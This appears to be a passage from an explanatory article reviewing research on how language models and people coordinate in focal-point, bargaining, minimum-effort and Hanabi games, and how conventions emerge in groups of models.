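The Nottingham loss is larger for pairs of a person and the model than for the pool as a whole. If half the answers came from people, a quarter of the pairs in the pool were two people, a quarter were two copies of the model, and half were one of each. People scored 2.18 with each other, and the pool scored about 1.31. Copies of the model can't average below 1 with each other, so the mixed pairs scored at most about 1.03. Without the added instruction, a person and the model matched hardly more often than chance, and perhaps less often.

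### Two reasons why models agree

Two copies of a model may agree simply because the model nearly always gives the same answer. If one model always names Tokyo when asked for a city and another always names Paris, each always matches its own copies but never the other model. In general, two players who choose option *i* with probabilities *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ match with probability ∑ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. To match, different models therefore need overlapping preferences or a way of reasoning that leads them to the same option.

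*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* separates these causes using data from 16 models and 301 people in the United States. The models, queried in November 2025, included GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. The questions didn't list any options, so the order of options could not affect the answers.

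| Chance of the same answer | Just picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Lack of variation explains much of the agreement between copies of the same model. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, agreed with itself 92 or 93 per cent of the time in all three tasks, including the one where it was supposed to differ. But different models also agreed with each other much more often than people did, and their agreement rose by 16 percentage points when they tried to match. The number 1 made up 6 per cent of the models' answers when they were just picking and 79 per cent when they were trying to match. Mehta and colleagues saw people make the same switch in 1994.

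These models therefore found more focal points in open questions than the results from the Nottingham lists would suggest. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the lists may not be the only reason for the gap.

When a model's partner is known to be a copy with the same instructions, the model's own most common answer is a good choice. If the partner could be any model, consistency is misleading, because a model can give the same answer every time and still never match a different model. If the two need to choose different actions, their similarity makes coordination harder.

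Telling models who their partner was made little difference. Agreement between copies of the same model rose by 1.7 percentage points when they were told they faced a copy, and by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant, when they were told they faced a person. The researchers compared models only with other models, so this doesn't show how often a model would match a real person.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy can make it play worse. Hayler and colleagues gave language models the original cat-and-dog game, where Ana can show Ben the animal at a cost of 5 or send him a free signal with a light. In Ana's role, GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent when told that Ben was an identical copy. It turned on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so Ben couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

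### When the payoffs matter too

Models did better with people on a version of the bargaining table game, where distance provides a cue. Two players assign every disc on a grid to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices by 93 university students. The table shows what different kinds of first player and their human partners earned across the games.

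| First player | First player's payoff | Human partner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

Both players earned more when the model replaced one of the people, though the simple rule based on distance did even better. People did better with the larger model, averaging 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with the 20-billion-parameter version. More reasoning again did not improve the results. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff slightly lowered it.

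In the minimum-effort game, large groups of people usually move towards the lowest possible effort. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested a version of the game on 41 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ten players, all run by the same model, chose efforts from 0 to 10 over five rounds. Each player earned twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own, the same ratio of benefit to cost as in the Texas experiment. Goeree and Holt's test gives 10 × 1/2 = 5, far above 1, so effort should have fallen, but 64 per cent of the results were close to the efficient outcome.

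One likely reason is that copies of a model vary so little that each player in effect faces a single partner. A large group is at risk if even one member chooses low, and a group built from several different models could easily include such a member. Kumar and colleagues found no benefit from asking models to reason step by step, but asking them to consider the other players' thinking moved them slightly closer to the efficient outcome across the study's six games.

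*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a wider survey that includes stag hunts, the battle of the sexes and a focal-point game. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent across 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma varied much more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that seldom cooperates may therefore still coordinate well when the players' interests align.

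The coordination figure is hard to interpret beyond that, partly because Affonso includes matching pennies, a game that one player wins by matching and the other by differing. The games also lasted several rounds, so players could learn from each other's choices. The newest models played only against fixed strategies.

Repetition does not always help models coordinate. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studies a guessing game in which players see feedback only on their group as a whole. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for models than for people. Some people kept the same guess throughout a game, so the other players had fewer changing guesses to adjust to. No model did this, and many kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the answer.

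### Do newer models handle strangers better?

Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine small coordination games and found that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of them. They also asked models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write programs to play the games.

These programs often drew a rule from the words, but not always the same one. In the cat-and-dog game, some ranked "on" before "off" and "cat" before "dog", so they used "on" for the cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they used "off" for the cat. An alphabetical rule can also give the opposite result in translation, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

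In another game, players could match on a lever worth 1.01, slightly more than the others, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the best-paying option in games of this kind. Either choice makes sense, but a player who chooses the arrow will fail to match one who chooses the higher payoff. People fail to coordinate in much the same way when they face two competing cues.

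More capable models didn't reliably avoid this problem. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always showed Ben the animal, which is the best choice with a stranger, while several much larger models did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

A shared written principle helped more. Hayler and colleagues told models to reject any plan that relied on an arbitrary signal or division of roles. The instruction reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also stopped the models from forming a convention during play in games where they needed one.

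The newest programs, which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Chirra and colleagues, do much better with unfamiliar partners. In a harder version of Yokai, where players have to remember the cards they have seen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 when paired with programs from other runs. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

Better models are only part of the explanation. The earlier programs came from a single attempt, while Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision was essential for consistently good results. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners and checked its program against them. The goal also mattered, because when the researchers asked only for a high score with a program's own partner, more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

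These programs play long games in which they can watch a partner and adjust, so their success doesn't show that the models would choose the same answer as a stranger on a one-off question.

Language models that choose each Hanabi move directly seem to be held back more by a lack of skill than by private codes. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests 17 models and finds that when two different models play together, their score falls between the scores each gets when playing with a copy of itself. Pairs of separately trained self-play agents don't follow this pattern. Misread hints still cause losses, though. In a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that many failures came from mismatched assumptions. For example, a player might assume that every hinted card was meant to be played when their partner didn't intend that.

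### Conventions that arise in groups of models

Models that share no focal point can still develop a convention by playing repeatedly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired two copies of a model at random from a group of 24. Each copy in the pair chose one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. A copy could see only its own last five games and was not told that it belonged to a group.

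Every group settled on one letter. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did so within about 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Agents settled on some letters more often than others. When they could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which most had preferred from the start. But favourites also emerged when the agents had no initial preference. With only two letters to choose from, agents kept a letter 99 per cent of the time after it matched and dropped it 97 per cent of the time after it failed. By their third game, they were treating the two letters differently. They chose M 85 per cent of the time after one sequence of results, but chose Q only 45 per cent of the time after the same sequence with M and Q swapped. Testing a single agent on its first choice would have missed this bias.

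Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the experiment can't distinguish a new convention from behavior the models learned from their training text. The difference may not matter to a stranger who only wants to predict what a group will do, but it matters more for predicting whether models would form conventions in a situation unlike any in that text.

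*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that interaction among agents can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override an existing one, and that above a critical group size the outcome stops depending on chance. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), which reviews that work, any group above that size that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The result for large groups comes from simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured from four real models.

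Such a word can still be a convention by Lewis's definition, because in some cases the other word would also have been stable once everyone used it. But a newcomer who knew which model the group was running could work out the word without any record of the group's past.

Conventions among models can also be harder to change than those among people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares 12 models with experiments in which a committed minority of 21 to 25 per cent was enough to make a group of people switch conventions. Of the seven models for which the researchers could estimate this tipping point, two switched at 20 per cent and five needed a minority of 30 per cent or more. In two other models, no minority they tested could overturn the convention.
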